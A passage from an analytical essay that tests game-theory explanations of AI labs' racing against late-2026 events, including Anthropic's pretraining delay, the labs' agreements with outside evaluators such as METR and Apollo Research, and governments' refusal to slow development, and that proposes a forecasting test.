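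Meta's position is harder to classify. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He also said that Meta had delayed one of its models, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma should instead want everyone to slow down, but not want to slow down alone. Meta's delay may have prevented losses to the company itself, while an industry-wide slowdown might have made it harder to catch up with the leaders. Or Zuckerberg may have trusted his own company's judgement and not been thinking strategically about the others.

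### What became of the evaluators

Both companies had begun carrying out the evaluator pledge by mid-November, though on different terms. Where OpenAI's terms differ between evaluators, the table gives those for Apollo Research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in more limited roles | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
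| Access | Six METR staff see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Each evaluator gets selected models, data and tools for a specific assessment |
| Conversations with staff | METR asked for private interviews | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

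The details about Anthropic come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements and concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

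OpenAI thus narrowed Altman's pledge when it had to carry it out, as the racing explanation predicts. The Reuters report carried by NDTV adds that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But Anthropic had similar secrets to protect and still came much closer to keeping its promise. It may have found this easier because it had already worked with METR for a year. Neither case shows whether the companies would keep a promise about speed.

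### Anthropic slows one model

Anthropic's largest unilateral step was to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, no safety or security incident triggered the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

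Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence than OpenAI's pauses against the claim that racing is a dominant strategy, because Anthropic wasn't repairing the damage from a particular accident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He didn't say whether a gap of that size would count as the "significant lead" in the February policy, so the delay could either follow that policy or go beyond it.

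The delay may still have hurt Anthropic's position in the race only slightly. Better security protects a lead from theft, and Anthropic had just released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so the lab has more of it when research resumes. By that model's formula, stopping all capability research for the first six weeks of an 18-month race would delay the finish by only about two weeks. Anthropic held back much less work than that, delaying one stage of training for one model.

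Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares, listed earlier that month, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. But they learned about several other plans at the same time, and some may have hoped that regulation would protect the company from new competitors.

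Under one of those plans, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for everyone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would accept more restraint under a common rule than alone, while a company in a deadlock would oppose the rule. Anthropic's position is therefore evidence against a deadlock, if it really wants the law.

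Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 21 months of progress in a year, measured at the earlier rate. An observer could call this racing because the pace rose, or restraint because it might have risen further without the delay, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have gone otherwise.

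Anthropic cut details from METR's report that a company would withhold whether it was trying to keep its lead or to slow the race. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the cuts included most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could "accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts as both commercially necessary and safer for everyone.

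### Governments decline to slow down

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both responses fit governments that prefer to race, but they also fit a stag hunt in which neither government trusts the other.

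On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord set no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. It may have had some effect on inspection, since OpenAI said its November agreements with evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Governments that hoped to coordinate later would need both measures, but governments that wanted only to win could also agree to them without giving up much.

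The refusal also leaves the companies' larger promises untested. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful ways to coordinate on pace are legally difficult and need government support, so if companies don't slow down together, the reason could be the law rather than a preference for racing.

Trump's statements also don't show what the US government would do under different leadership. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

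### Why this record cannot settle the matter

Most of these events are nearly as likely under one explanation as under another. Suppose an analyst starts with equal confidence in all three, and thinks a short pause after a company's own accident has a 60% chance if racing is dominant, 80% if both equilibria exist and 70% if developers aren't playing an equilibrium. Seeing such a pause would change the analyst's confidence from 33% each to 29%, 38% and 33%. If a company instead stopped for a year with no accident while its rivals raced, the chances might be 2%, 10% and 20%. That would cut confidence in dominant racing from 33% to 6%, but no leading developer has done anything like it.

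The payoffs are also hidden. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its directors weighed a few weeks of progress against a lawsuit, so an analyst can choose payoffs that fit whatever the company did.

There are few cases, and they aren't independent. The Hugging Face break-in influenced OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's essay, and the essay in turn influenced Altman's pledge. Counting the pause, the essay and the pledge as separate signs of restraint would exaggerate the evidence. Counting each new model as a separate sign of racing would be a similar mistake, since a company may have planned several releases together.

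Outsiders' knowledge also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal, and when. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October. In between, a rival without inside information could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. If that rival had slowed down in response, an analyst looking only at the dates might think it had slowed down while OpenAI raced, when it was trying to match OpenAI's pause.

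### What a fair test would need

An analyst can avoid fitting the explanation to the outcome by publishing the payoffs, actions and dates in advance. To help establish the payoffs, each developer's directors could rank the four outcomes of the race game and estimate the risk of catastrophe, then give their answers to an independent body to publish later. Directors might adjust their answers to look responsible, so the analyst should also state payoffs inferred from spending, contracts and earlier decisions.

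The actions need precise definitions. "Slowing down" could mean starting no training run above a stated size or keeping capability research below a stated share of computing power. Embedded evaluators could check either limit. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same definition to both companies if they gave it access to the necessary records.

The analyst should then forecast what each company will do by a fixed date in several situations. This table gives made-up forecasts of the chance that a company pauses large training runs within three months.

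| Situation | Racing is dominant | Both equilibria exist | Companies slow only after their own accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators confirm that the rival has paused, with no accident at the company | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| The rival races and the company has an accident | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| The rival races and the company has no accident | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The top row is the best test of whether racing is dominant, because it changes what a company believes about its rival without changing the company's own accident record. If companies rarely respond to a rival's confirmed pause, lack of trust probably isn't the main obstacle. The middle row tests the accident rule. The bottom row describes much of ordinary business and doesn't help distinguish between the explanations.

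The number of cases needed depends on how sharply the forecasts differ. If the true explanation gives each event a 70% chance and its competitor gives it 50%, an analyst would need about 36 independent events, on average, for the evidence to favour the true explanation by 20 to 1. If the true explanation gives each event a 90% chance instead, about eight would be enough. Even eight could take years to collect from a handful of frontier companies, so researchers should include routine decisions, such as release dates and safety delays, as well as the rare large ones.

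Anthropic's delay offers an early chance to test the racing explanation. Before January, forecasters could publish the probability that pretraining will begin that month, and how that probability would change if Google or OpenAI started a larger run first. A January start would be weak evidence of racing by itself, because Anthropic has already announced it. A longer delay while a rival was visibly pulling ahead would be harder to explain as racing.
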